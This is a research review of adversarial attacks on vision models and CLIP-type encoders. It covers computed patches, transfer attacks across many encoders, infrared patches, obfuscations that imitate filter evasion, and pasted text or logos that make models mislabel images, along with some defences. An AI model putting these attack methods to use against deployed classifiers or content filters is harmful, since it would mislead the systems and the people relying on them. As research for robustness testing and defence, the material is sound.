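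These results suggest that occlusion by a pasted object should affect a transformer less. But a black square, unlike a pasted object, has no features of another class, so a model that can recognize a half-hidden bee could still confuse the visible half with features of a traffic light.

ResNet50's collapse may also be largely due to its training. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) pointed out that DeiT is usually trained with data augmentation (random edits to the training images), which the original ResNet training lacks. They retrained ResNet50 and ResNet18 with exactly the same settings as DeiT and compared each with a DeiT of similar size and accuracy.

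The researchers took photographs that both models in a pair classified correctly, altered squares within them, and measured how many each model then got wrong. In one test, they damaged random squares with 15 kinds of severe corruption, such as noise and blur. They call these squares "naturally corrupted", but the squares are damaged pieces of the original photograph, unlike the natural patches pasted in during a copy/paste attack. In the other test, an algorithm computed new pixels for one to four squares to make the correct class as improbable as possible.

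| Squares changed, out of 196 | ResNet50 errors | DeiT-small errors |
|---|---|---|
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| All 196 corrupted | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1 computed | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 computed | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 computed | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer coped better with corrupted squares and worse with computed ones. The smaller pair of models showed the same pattern.

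### How attention can shut out a patch or spread it

Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. For each square *i*, an attention layer computes a query vector $q_i$ and a key vector $k_i$, each with *d* numbers. The weight that square *i* gives to square *j* is

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

If a corrupted square's key matches few queries, the other squares take little information from it. DeiT's attention maps had lower weights on corrupted squares that covered the main object, while ResNet's feature maps looked almost the same as for the clean image.

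A computed square can have the opposite effect. Suppose all 196 keys match a query equally well, so each square gets about 0.5% of the weight. If an attacker raises one square's exponent by 5, its weight grows 148-fold before normalisation, and its share becomes about 43%. Later layers can then spread its influence across the whole image. In the experiments, the square drew less attention than this, and most of DeiT's attention stayed on the original object, but the diverted part was enough to change the label.

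In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) used this effect against DETR, a transformer-based object detector. They computed a patch that moved one key towards the cluster of queries, so that all the queries attended to it and the detector missed the remaining objects. It is an open question whether an ordinary object, such as the elephant in Rosenfeld's living room, can attract attention as strongly.

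Computed patches may also rely on details that no ordinary object would match, such as pixels tuned to the transformer's grid, which a photograph of a traffic light does not have. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports a finding by Gu and colleagues that moving a patch one pixel off this grid could sharply reduce its success.

Comparisons give conflicting results even for computed patterns. Naseer and colleagues found transformers more robust than ResNet50 against patches designed to work on any photograph. *Patch-Fool* (2022) attacked a single square of the image with a method that targets attention, and concluded that transformers are not necessarily more robust. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, describe the literature as conflicting and cite one comparison that trained both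 designs the same way and found them about equally robust. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in whether a patch has to work on many photographs or just one, and in whether the networks had the same training.

### Photographs combined with other photographs

The closest evidence on natural content comes from *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023), in which Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues applied 22 kinds of edit to ImageNet photographs. The edits imitated those that people use to get forbidden images past content filters.

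Several of these edits add an unrelated photograph. "PhotoComposition" shrinks the original and pastes it at a random position on another photograph. "PerspectiveComposition" fits the original into a scene, for example on a phone's screen or in a window, where parts of the scene may cover it. Both compositions insert the picture with the correct label, which reverses the usual copy/paste arrangement. "ImageOverlay" lays a semi-transparent photograph over the original, and "Interleave" alternates strips of the two.

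The scoring suits the question better than standard ImageNet scoring. Stimberg and colleagues used 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair, and chose added photographs that showed none of them. For each category, they averaged the model's probabilities over the ImageNet classes in that category, then took the category with the highest average as the model's answer. A model therefore couldn't be marked wrong for identifying something in the added photograph. A wrong answer was normally a category that appeared in neither picture, much as "fly" was wrong for the bee and the traffic light.

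However, the method forces a choice among 16 categories. A model might give nearly all its probability to "cellular telephone", which is not one of them, and its answer would then depend on the little probability that remained. Some errors may also have occurred only because the original had become hard to make out, although the researchers had checked by eye that people could recognise at least 48 of 50 examples of each edit.

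They tested 38 pretrained models. Their main score counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under each of three edits, including PerspectiveComposition. Within each family of models, larger ones did better. ViT-B/8 had the highest score overall, about 62%. But the best convolutional network, the largest ConvNeXt, beat the best transformer on eight of the 22 edits. It led by 8.7 percentage points on PhotoComposition, one of the edits most like a copy/paste attack.

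On ImageOverlay, larger models scored higher than smaller ones in the newer families, but size made almost no difference among the older Inception and ResNet models. CLIP models did better on PerspectiveComposition than ImageNet-trained models with the same kind of image encoder. Stimberg and colleagues suspect that CLIP had seen similar pictures in training, since photographs of screens and windows are common.

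That explanation fits their experiments with data augmentation, in which every model was a ResNet50. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels, gave the best results on PhotoComposition. MixUp, which blends two whole images, gave the best results on ImageOverlay. Training on combined pictures apparently helps a model classify combined pictures, even when its architecture and size stay the same.

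It is hard to isolate the effect of architecture because the families differ in other ways. Nearly all the ConvNeXt and ViT models were trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection than the usual ImageNet. This extra training helped one family of ResNets on every edit, but did not help a base-size ConvNeXt on PerspectiveComposition or Interleave. The researchers had also tuned the edits to fool a large ResNet, which probably put related models at a disadvantage.

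The main limitation of these experiments as tests of copy/paste attacks is that nobody chose the added photographs to fool a model, and the edits used the same 10 or 14 photographs for every category. Even the patches that SNAFUE selected for a convolutional classifier were mostly unreliable. A few arbitrary photographs can show how well a model handles clutter on average, but they would probably miss the rare combinations an attacker would look for.

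### Computed patterns and the largest encoders

Researchers have tested much larger CLIP encoders, but with computed patterns rather than combined images of objects. Silva and colleagues added faint noise to whole images, changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255. With full access to each model, their attack succeeded on 98.3% of images for the large model, ViT-L/14, about the same as for the base models, ViT-B/16 (98.4%) and ViT-B/32 (97.4%).

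Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, attacked encoders to which they had no access during the search. They computed one pattern δ that they could add to any image, using a set of substitute encoders $f_1,\dots,f_k$:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

This pushes an image's embedding away from its original position without aiming for a particular wrong answer. At each step, the search favoured the substitutes that the current pattern fooled least, but also tried ones it had rarely used. The largest run used 64 substitutes.

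The researchers then tested the pattern on nine other CLIP encoders, ranging from ResNet-50 to ViT-bigG/14. They defined success as the share of its original accuracy that an encoder lost. Faint noise made with a single substitute had an average success of 31.2% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for noise made with 64 substitutes. The noise made with 64 substitutes also lowered the caption scores of four generative vision-language models by 29% to 64% on photographs from COCO, even though the search had used only CLIP encoders.

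A visible patch computed with 64 substitutes did even more damage, with an average success of 99.9% on ImageNet across nine encoders. For the average to be that high, each encoder, including ViT-bigG/14, must have lost more than 98% of its accuracy, so size alone doesn't protect an encoder from a strong enough computed patch.

Huang and colleagues let the patch's size vary. They penalised large patches during the search, but made the penalty weaker in the runs with more substitutes. Success was 48.1% with 16 substitutes and 54.9% with 32, so the jump to 99.9% may partly reflect a bigger patch, since a patch that covers enough of a photograph will ruin accuracy whatever it shows.

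The effect of the noise depended somewhat on architecture. Patterns made with convolutional substitutes worked poorly on transformers, but those made with transformers worked on both kinds of encoder. The search favoured encoders that were hard to fool. It used transformers most, and ViT-H/14 models were among its most frequent choices, which suggests that large transformers resist such noise somewhat better.

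*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual encoders attacked with a patch for infrared cameras. The researchers first adapted four CLIP-type encoders to infrared images. They then computed a patch of curved grid lines, with a width one quarter of a person's height, and placed it on people in 300 infrared versions of COCO photographs. The attack succeeded if the encoder chose any of the 79 categories other than "person". They compared the patch with three simpler designs, including one like a QR code.

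| Encoder | Curved-line patch | Best of the simpler designs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 61.7% | 34.0% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.3% | 22.7% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.0% | 27.7% |

The two ViT-L/14 encoders have the same design and size, yet their results differ by 60 percentage points. The difference presumably comes from how they were trained, which seems to matter more here than size. But OpenAI's encoder was the default model for optimising the patch in later experiments. If Hu and colleagues also used it to optimise the patch here, its figure would be inflated compared with the others.

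### Why computed patterns are weak evidence about real objects

In experiments by Gu and colleagues, DeiT-small resisted corrupted squares better than ResNet50 did but computed squares much worse, so resistance to one kind of change did not predict resistance to the other. Therefore, even if one patch can defeat nine encoders, it doesn't follow that natural objects can defeat them too.

The clothing and traffic test already showed a wide gap between synthetic and natural patches on a convolutional network, and there is no obvious reason for that gap to disappear in a transformer.

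Many of the patterns that Huang and colleagues computed look like buildings to people, but CLIP encoders matched them with unrelated concepts, including cheese. We therefore cannot assume that a pattern works because of what it looks like to us, and pasting in a photograph of a building would be a poor way to reproduce the effect.

Sometimes the resemblance does give a useful clue, as when coloured circles in a synthetic patch led to the traffic light. The infrared patch, a net of curved lines, may offer another. In four of the six examples that Hu and colleagues show for OpenAI's encoder, the person is labelled a "zebra" or a "giraffe", animals with bold stripes or a net-like coat. Ordinary clothing with a similar pattern might cause the same error if the pattern showed up in infrared.

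## Theory: what happens when one representation must hold several objects

If an ordinary photograph of a traffic light makes a model mistake a bee for a fly, the cause probably lies in how the model represents these objects. One simple explanation is that many image models compress the whole picture into a single embedding before choosing a label. When the picture shows two objects, that embedding has to represent both, and it can resemble the embedding of a third object.

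### A worked example in two dimensions

This example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, with the class "bee" at an angle of 0 degrees, "traffic light" at 90 degrees and "fly" at 45 degrees. Suppose also that the embedding of a combined picture is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of its parts:

$$v=(1-w)\,u_{\text{bee}}+w\,u_{\text{light}}$$

Here *w* is the weight of the traffic light. The mixture lies at the angle arctan(*w*/(1−*w*)), and the model picks the class whose direction is nearest.

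An equal mixture lies at 45 degrees, so the model labels it "fly" although the picture contains no fly. A mixture of 0.8 bee and 0.2 traffic light lies at about 14 degrees and is still labeled "bee". The label changes to "fly" at 22.5 degrees, halfway between bee and fly, where *w* is about 0.29. It changes to "traffic light" when *w* exceeds about 0.71.

The example makes the error easy by putting "fly" exactly between the other two classes. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, where such an arrangement is much less likely. Let *a* be the cosine similarity between the directions of "fly" and "bee", *b* that between "fly" and "traffic light", and *c* that between "bee" and "traffic light". Comparing the three scores for a mixture shows that "fly" can win at some weight only if

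$$b-c>1-a$$

"Fly" must be closer to "traffic light" than "bee" is, by a margin greater than 1 − *a*, where *a* is the similarity between "fly" and "bee". If *a* is 0.9, a margin just over 0.1 is enough. If *a* is 0.3, the margin must exceed 0.7, so the inserted object would itself have to look a lot like the target.

This fits Casper and colleagues' finding that, on a ResNet18, unrelated insertions could change an answer to a similar class but almost never to a distant one. It also explains how a patch can work even though their filter removed every candidate patch for which the target ranked in the top ten. For a traffic light alone, "fly" can rank far down the list as long as it scores far enough above "bee".

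*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) points out that the world contains far more object concepts than CLIP's embeddings have dimensions. The concepts' directions therefore can't all be at right angles, and some classes must overlap. But the condition above requires much more than a slight overlap, so most combinations of three classes should not meet it. If averaging is the cause, copy/paste attacks should exist but take some searching to find.

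### Does CLIP add up the objects in a picture?

In a vision transformer, the mixing could happen where attention gathers information from the image patches into the class token. But the attention weights change with the image, and other steps in the network are not linear, so experiments are needed to tell whether two objects add up in the final embedding.

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, used computer-generated scenes to test whether CLIP's embedding of a scene is approximately the sum of contributions from its objects. In one collection, each scene showed two animals, drawn from eight species and 12 colours. They estimated each object's contribution by averaging the embeddings of all the scenes that contained it, then added the contributions of the two objects in a scene. The sums accounted for 75% of the variation among the scene embeddings,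 or 84% with contributions estimated separately for each position. For an untrained network the figures were 47% and 53%, so training accounts for only part of the effect.

They could also edit a scene by changing only its embedding. Using images of simple coloured shapes, they subtracted one object's contribution from CLIP's embedding and added another's. The nearest real embedding was almost always that of the intended scene. This still worked 97% of the time when they took the contributions from pictures of single objects. An object's embedding in isolation is therefore a good guide to what it adds to the embedding of a picture with something else in it, as the worked example assumes.

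The remaining 16% to 25% of the variation could still matter, because a difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity can determine which of two close classes the model picks. Uselis and colleagues did not look for pairs of objects whose representations sum to that of a third object. Their result supports the premise of the averaging argument but does not show how often averaging leads to the error.

The weights in the mixture are far from equal. In *CLIP Under the Microscope*, Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) rendered scenes with one large object and three small ones, then found the single-object picture whose embedding was most similar to each scene's. Across seven CLIP-type models, that picture showed the large object in 60% to 87% of cases. In everyday photographs from COCO, the largest object was the match only 37% to 44% of the time, still more than the 25% expected if four objects were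 equally likely to match. The researchers also found that the class token gives larger objects more attention, presumably because they fill more squares.

The shares of the four objects in these results add up to 100%, so the results seem to leave out cases where the best match was an object absent from the scene. Those cases matter most for a copy/paste attack.

Factors other than size also affect how strongly a model responds to an object. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) describes a photograph of a person with a motorcycle in which CLIP responded strongly to "motorcycle", treated the person as part of it, and hardly responded to "person". *CLIP Is Shortsighted* attributes this kind of bias to training on short captions, which tend to name only the salient objects. A conspicuous inserted object may therefore get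 more weight than its area suggests.

Adding a candidate caption that names both objects may not avoid the problem, because CLIP's text encoder favors the object mentioned first. When Abbasi and colleagues matched captions listing four objects to captions naming one, the closest match named the first-mentioned object in 44% to 71% of cases. "A bee and a traffic light" and "a traffic light and a bee" may therefore get different scores for the same picture.

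### When features come loose from their objects

If CLIP merely added up features, its representation of a picture would record red, yellow, a cube and a sphere, but not which colour goes with which shape. Keeping track of these pairings is called binding. A binding failure resembles the bee case in that the model can report an absent object, using features of two that are present.

*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested this by having CLIP choose among five captions for each picture of rendered shapes. When the picture showed a single object, CLIP chose the right caption 92% to 98% of the time. Other pictures showed two objects, such as a red cube and a yellow sphere. The captions for that picture were the correct "red cube", the incorrect "yellow cube" and "red sphere", and two others drawn at random. Accuracy on two-object pictures fell to between 7% and 31%, depending on the combinations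 of colour and shape.

A model that detected only which words applied somewhere in the picture could rule out the random captions and guess among the other three, scoring about 33%. CLIP did no better. On the test set where it scored 31%, it got both the colour and the shape wrong in only 1.5% of its errors, so it rarely chose a caption unrelated to the scene.

CLIP can also do worse than chance at naming an object's colour when the picture shows two objects. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) put photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and asked CLIP to choose the colour of one from five options. CLIP was almost perfect when the picture showed only one item. With two, it chose the other item's colour about 80% of the time, for example calling a lemon purple when it was beside an eggplant.

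Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. Their explanation is that the word "lemon" already implies yellow, so "yellow lemon" matches only the lemon in the picture, while "purple lemon" also matches the eggplant through its colour. When they repeated the test with unnaturally coloured items, such as a red lemon and a green eggplant, CLIP chose between the two colours almost at random, even though the lemon was plainly red. Neither colour was now strongly linked to either object.

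The same bias could help a copy/paste attack. A label that fits neither object perfectly may still score highest if it is associated with both. For example, "clean room" may match an image of a corridor and an igloo better than "corridor" does, although Mu and Andreas demonstrated that error on a convolutional network, not on CLIP. A polysemantic neuron could link even concepts that people consider unrelated.

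Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) assume in *TokenSwap* that objects dominate CLIP-type embeddings and that relations between objects contribute only a small amount ε. Swapping the subject and object of a caption then moves its embedding by an amount of order ε, while a caption about something else lies much further away. This conclusion follows closely from the assumption, so it adds little evidence, but it suggests that adding a traffic light to a picture should move the embedding much more than rearranging what is already there.

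CLIP's image embeddings still contain information about which objects are present. Uselis and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these embeddings, and it identified both objects correctly in 96% of two-object scenes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) had already traced the failure to the comparison between images and texts. Uselis and colleagues say this failure probably occurs because CLIP combines features differently for each object, so its two encoders don't learn a common rule that also covers new combinations.

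They then trained small models from scratch on artificial scenes. Once the models had seen enough of the possible objects, often 30% to 40%, they recognised new combinations almost perfectly. A single embedding can therefore hold two objects without confusing them, so the confusion in CLIP seems to come from its training.

### Models that keep the regions separate

A typical generative vision-language model does not have to average the objects in a picture. Its language model could identify the bee from the embeddings of some regions and the traffic light from the embeddings of others.

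There is good evidence that the separate embeddings hold more information. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made pictures with 18 coloured shapes out of 64 possible combinations. They measured how much a representation *Z* reveals about the list *O* of objects present:

$$\beta(Z)=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

*H*(*O*) is the uncertainty about the list before seeing *Z*, here 39.9 bits, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains after. Small networks were trained to read the list from the embeddings of DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer. The class token resolved 48.5% of the uncertainty, and the full set of squares resolved 92.2%. To find an object, the network that read the squares almost always gave most weight to the square that showed it.

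This test is much harder than the two-object scenes, which probably explains why the class token did so poorly here while the simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings got 96%. The researchers acknowledge an important limitation, which is that they measured what another network could extract. A vision-language model may not use everything its image encoder provides.

Experiments suggest that vision-language models often fail to bind features to the right objects. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on tasks borrowed from psychology. All four were always right when asked whether a picture contained a green circle among as many as 50 red ones. In another task, they had to find a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone identified the target. Accuracy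 was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew.

Half of the pictures had no target, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 50% of the time. *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025) notes that weaker models often default to this answer. Some of the errors may therefore come from failing to find the target rather than from confusing features.

A description task gives clearer evidence that models mix up the features of different objects. Campbell and colleagues counted the groups of three objects in each scene in which one pair shared one feature and another pair shared a different one, such as a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle. A model that mixed up these features could report a yellow X that wasn't there. The models made the most mistakes in scenes with the most groups of this kind. In a counting task, they were accurate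 up to about five objects and did best when every object had its own colour and shape. Similar objects seem to interfere with each other more than dissimilar ones.

Two of the four models did better when the objects were presented separately. GPT-4v named all the objects' features correctly in 85% of problems when six objects appeared in one picture, and in every problem when the same objects were split into pairs across three pictures. GPT-4o improved from 97% to 100%, and the other two models made no errors in either format. Huang, Li and colleagues report a related case in which a model described one cell of a visual puzzle as "a triangle with an X inside", combining shapes from neighbouring cells.

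*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-VL. The study compared the model's embeddings of single coloured letters with two idealised patterns. In one, letters that share a colour or a shape have partly similar embeddings. In the other, every combination of colour and shape has its own code. The model's embeddings correlated more strongly with the first pattern (0.93) than with the second (0.63). A red L and a green L therefore have separate but partly similar embeddings, and the language model can confuse them when it answers.

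The researchers then trained two versions of the model to search among 50 objects. One answered directly, while the other first listed the position, colour and shape of each object, one by one. Both were nearly perfect when the picture contained one target, as in training. When it contained several, which should make the task easier, only the version that listed the objects kept its accuracy. In a similar counting test, the direct version was trained on up to ten objects, and its accuracy fell to 0% on larger numbers.

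Training also affects this bias. In Yamada and colleagues' fruit test, a version of BLIP-2 that writes captions still gave the other item's colour 48% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among five colours. Its training had included matching images to texts, as CLIP's does. OFA, which was trained only to generate text, showed almost no bias.

Separate region embeddings thus remove the need to average but don't guarantee a correct answer. However, most of the errors above come from crowded scenes of simple shapes, and the four models Campbell and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Models that write out their reasoning before answering may already go through the objects one by one.

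### What each account predicts

If a model averages the objects, a small insertion should leave the host's label in place, a large one should replace it, and an unrelated third label should appear only at sizes in between. Carter and colleagues found part of this pattern when they pasted a baseball beside a grey whale, since the model answered "great white shark" only when the baseball was small.

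The range depends on how similar the host and target are. If "fly" lay 20 degrees from "bee" in the worked example instead of 45, the label would flip at a weight of 0.15. SNAFUE's patches covered about 15% of the image, so even a patch weighted only by its area could succeed if the target class was similar enough to the host. If a model processes regions separately, the object's size should matter little once it is large enough to recognise, until it starts to cover the host.

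The two accounts differ most in which inserted objects they predict will fool the model. Under averaging, an object that closely resembles the host hardly moves the embedding. An unrelated object works better if its embedding lies on the target's side of the host's. Interference between separate embeddings instead requires shared features, so a wasp beside the bee should cause more errors than a traffic light, which has few features that could be mistaken for a bee's.

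They also differ in the expected effect of adding more objects. An equal mixture of *n* unrelated objects has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them, which is 0.71 for two objects, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. As the number grows, a class with a moderate similarity to all of them becomes more likely to score highest, even if the objects have nothing in common. Ten copies of the same traffic light would instead act like one large traffic light. For a model with separate regions, the number of shared features should matter more than the number of objects, and the model should easily handle one unrelated insertion.

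Cropping the picture around each object should help both kinds of model, so it can't show which of the two explanations is right. A better test would keep the picture whole and ask a generative model to describe each object in turn before naming the insect. This should make the error rarer if the model mixes up separate regions as it reads them, but should make little difference if the image encoder has already blended the bee with the traffic light.

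## Attacks on contrastive image-text models such as CLIP

CLIP reduces a whole picture to one embedding before comparing it with any label, so if averaging causes copy/paste errors, CLIP should make them. But most people who have tried to fool it with inserted content have pasted in words rather than objects, because OpenAI's researchers found soon after announcing CLIP that some of its neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

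### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied individual neurons in CLIP models with convolutional image encoders, concentrating on RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet50. Many neurons in its last convolutional layer responded to a concept in whatever form it appeared. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". The researchers called these multimodal neurons.

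Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 neurons to have one clear theme and 18% to be polysemantic, and could not interpret the rest. Some of the polysemantic neurons seemed to link concepts through their names. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The researchers did not rule out coincidence. If the links are not coincidental, CLIP may have confusions that an ordinary ImageNet classifier lacks, since such a classifier is not trained on the names of its classes.

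One of the multimodal neurons, for finance, responded to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", which suggested an easy attack. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the work, reports that activating this neuron by pasting dollar signs onto an image of a dog could make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

To measure how often this works, Goh and colleagues wrote the same text at eight fixed places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They classified the altered photographs with a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features, and did not count photographs that already received the target label.

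| Pasted text | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels, and the best attacks reached a 97% success rate. The researchers selected the words, finding some by inspecting neurons and others by trying all the short ImageNet class names, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse.

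The last two rows are the closest to a copy/paste attack, because "meow" and "$$$" don't name the target classes and the picture contains no Siamese cat or piggy bank. With "shark", by contrast, the answer is written on the picture.

Text pasted onto an image can also help CLIP classify it. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten class names onto the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When each image carried the correct name, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%, even though the label hid part of the picture. Fort could still change CLIP's answer to a class that matched neither the picture nor the text by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

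### Handwritten words in real scenes

The largest test with real photographs is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which uses 1,162 pictures of an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". As a control, the researchers painted over the word in the note's colour. The blank note covers just as much of the scene, so any difference in results must come from the word.

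Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the word. Across 99 contrastive models, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Westerhoff and colleagues also tested 11 generative models from 2025 or earlier with a multiple-choice question.

| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 99.2% | 33.9% |
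| CLIP ViT-bigG/14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

A contrastive model's size had no noticeable correlation with its accuracy under attack. Training data mattered much more. The accuracy of ViT-B/16 encoders ranged from 68% to 92% across ten different training datasets.

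Both versions of LLaVA in the table use the CLIP encoder from the first row. That encoder scored only 33.9% when matching images to labels on its own, but the larger LLaVA scored 84.9%. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects, and a better language model can use it. Westerhoff and colleagues also tried replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that had resisted the words better, but saw no clear gain.

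### How a pasted word differs from a pasted object

Written words in an image seem to influence CLIP's answer through a separate pathway from objects. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong class names onto ImageNet photographs and ran them through five CLIP encoders, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. At every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the classifier identified the word more than 99% of the time.

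Hufe and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention layer has several heads, each with its own set of weights, and they scored each head by how much of its attention goes to text:

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_t \mathbb{1}(t)\,A_t(x)}{\sum_t A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the weight that the class token gives to square *t* of image *x*, and $\mathbb{1}(t)$ is 1 if that square contains text and 0 otherwise. Most heads gave text no extra weight, but a few in the later layers had very high scores.

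They switched off these heads, starting with the highest scorers, by stopping them from adding anything to the class token. They kept a head off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with pasted words, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. Switching off the selected heads, at most about a tenth of a model's total, raised accuracy on the altered ImageNet pictures by 17 to 22 points. ViT-L's accuracy reached 72.2%, compared with 79.5% on pictures without pasted words, so the defence removed most of the damage.

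*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports a newer defence of this kind, which finds the components to suppress without labelled examples. The defence restored object recognition on five CLIP vision transformers and lowered general classification accuracy by less than 1%. Hufe and colleagues note that their own method protects only the class token, while generative models such as LLaVA read the embeddings of the separate squares, which still carry the word.

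Such a defence would probably not work against pasted objects. An image classifier can often work without recognising text, so its owner can switch off the attention heads that detect text. But CLIP needs the heads that detect traffic lights to tell whether a picture shows one.

Captions on the web often repeat the text visible in an image, so CLIP's training directly rewards matching a picture of the word "shark" with the label "shark". It does not similarly reward matching a photograph of a traffic light with the label "fly". Success rates for words are therefore a poor estimate of success rates for objects, and probably too high.

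### A search through logos and other graphics

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues came closer to testing natural patches. They collected 87,000 graphics and pieces of text from CC12M, a large set of captioned web images, and divided them into plain text, graphics containing text and graphics without text. For each target class, they pasted every candidate at random positions onto ten photographs from each of the other classes. They kept the candidates that most often produced the target label, looked for the best position for each, and measured success on new photographs.

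Their measure has a built-in control for occlusion:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{a})=c^{*}\;\wedge\; f(x_i^{\neg l})=c\big]$$

$x_i^{a}$ is photograph *i* with the graphic pasted in, and $x_i^{\neg l}$ is the same photograph with a blank mask in the same place. An attack succeeds if the model gives the target label $c^*$ with the graphic and the correct label *c* with the mask. The *N* photographs are those that the model still classifies correctly with the mask. SNAFUE's experiments lacked this kind of control.

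The patches were a tenth of the image's size, and some types of attack succeeded up to 90% of the time. Plain text worked best and graphics without text worked worst on every kind of model tested. Patches chosen for one encoder usually worked on others without a new search, though less well on SigLIP.

Some of the successful graphics without text resemble the natural patches in a copy/paste attack. Brown logos and animal symbols made the models label people as having brown hair, and red-and-white designs made them label photographs "Japan". Other graphics came much closer to depicting the answer, such as Airbus's own logo for the aircraft maker Airbus and moustaches for "man". Qraitem and colleagues did not filter out graphics that depict the target, as SNAFUE does with patches. Their text filter removed only exact class names, so "KID" could still be used as an attack for "child".

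The attacks could also succeed more easily on these tasks than on ImageNet. Some tasks had only two possible answers, such as smiling or frowning, and attacks worked better on tasks about human attributes than on those about aircraft or countries.

As a defence, the researchers added a description of the pasted item to the candidate captions, so that a caption could mention both the person and the logo. This lowered the attacks' success rate by up to 15%. It helped least against graphics without text, which suggests it may not work well against pasted objects.

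Larger encoders were more vulnerable to text in this study, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to their being better at reading it. This seems to conflict with Westerhoff and colleagues' survey of 99 models, which found no connection between vulnerability and size. The survey is better evidence on this point, because Qraitem and colleagues compared only three sizes of encoder, from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14.

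### What one neuron adds to the embedding

Gandelsman and colleagues attacked CLIP with objects instead of words, and chose the objects by analysing polysemantic neurons. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, which has 12 layers. Each layer applies attention and then processes each embedding separately. The neurons are the units of this second step.

Finding out what a neuron does to CLIP's answer is harder than it sounds. What a neuron adds directly to the class token hardly changes the output. Switching a neuron off and watching the output isn't reliable either, because other neurons make up for the loss. So the researchers measured what they call the second-order effect, which is everything a neuron contributes to the final image embedding by way of the later attention heads. For neuron *n* and image *I*, it is

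$$\phi_n(I)=\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_{i}a_{h,i}(I)\,p_{n,i}(I)\Big)\,P\,W_h\,w_n$$

The outer sum runs over every attention head *h* in the later layers. Only the bracket depends on the image. It multiplies the class token's attention *a* to each position *i* by the neuron's activation *p* there, and sums the products. Outside the bracket, $w_n$ is the vector the neuron adds to an embedding when it is active, the head's matrix $W_h$ transforms that vector, and the matrix *P* projects the result into the space that images and texts share.

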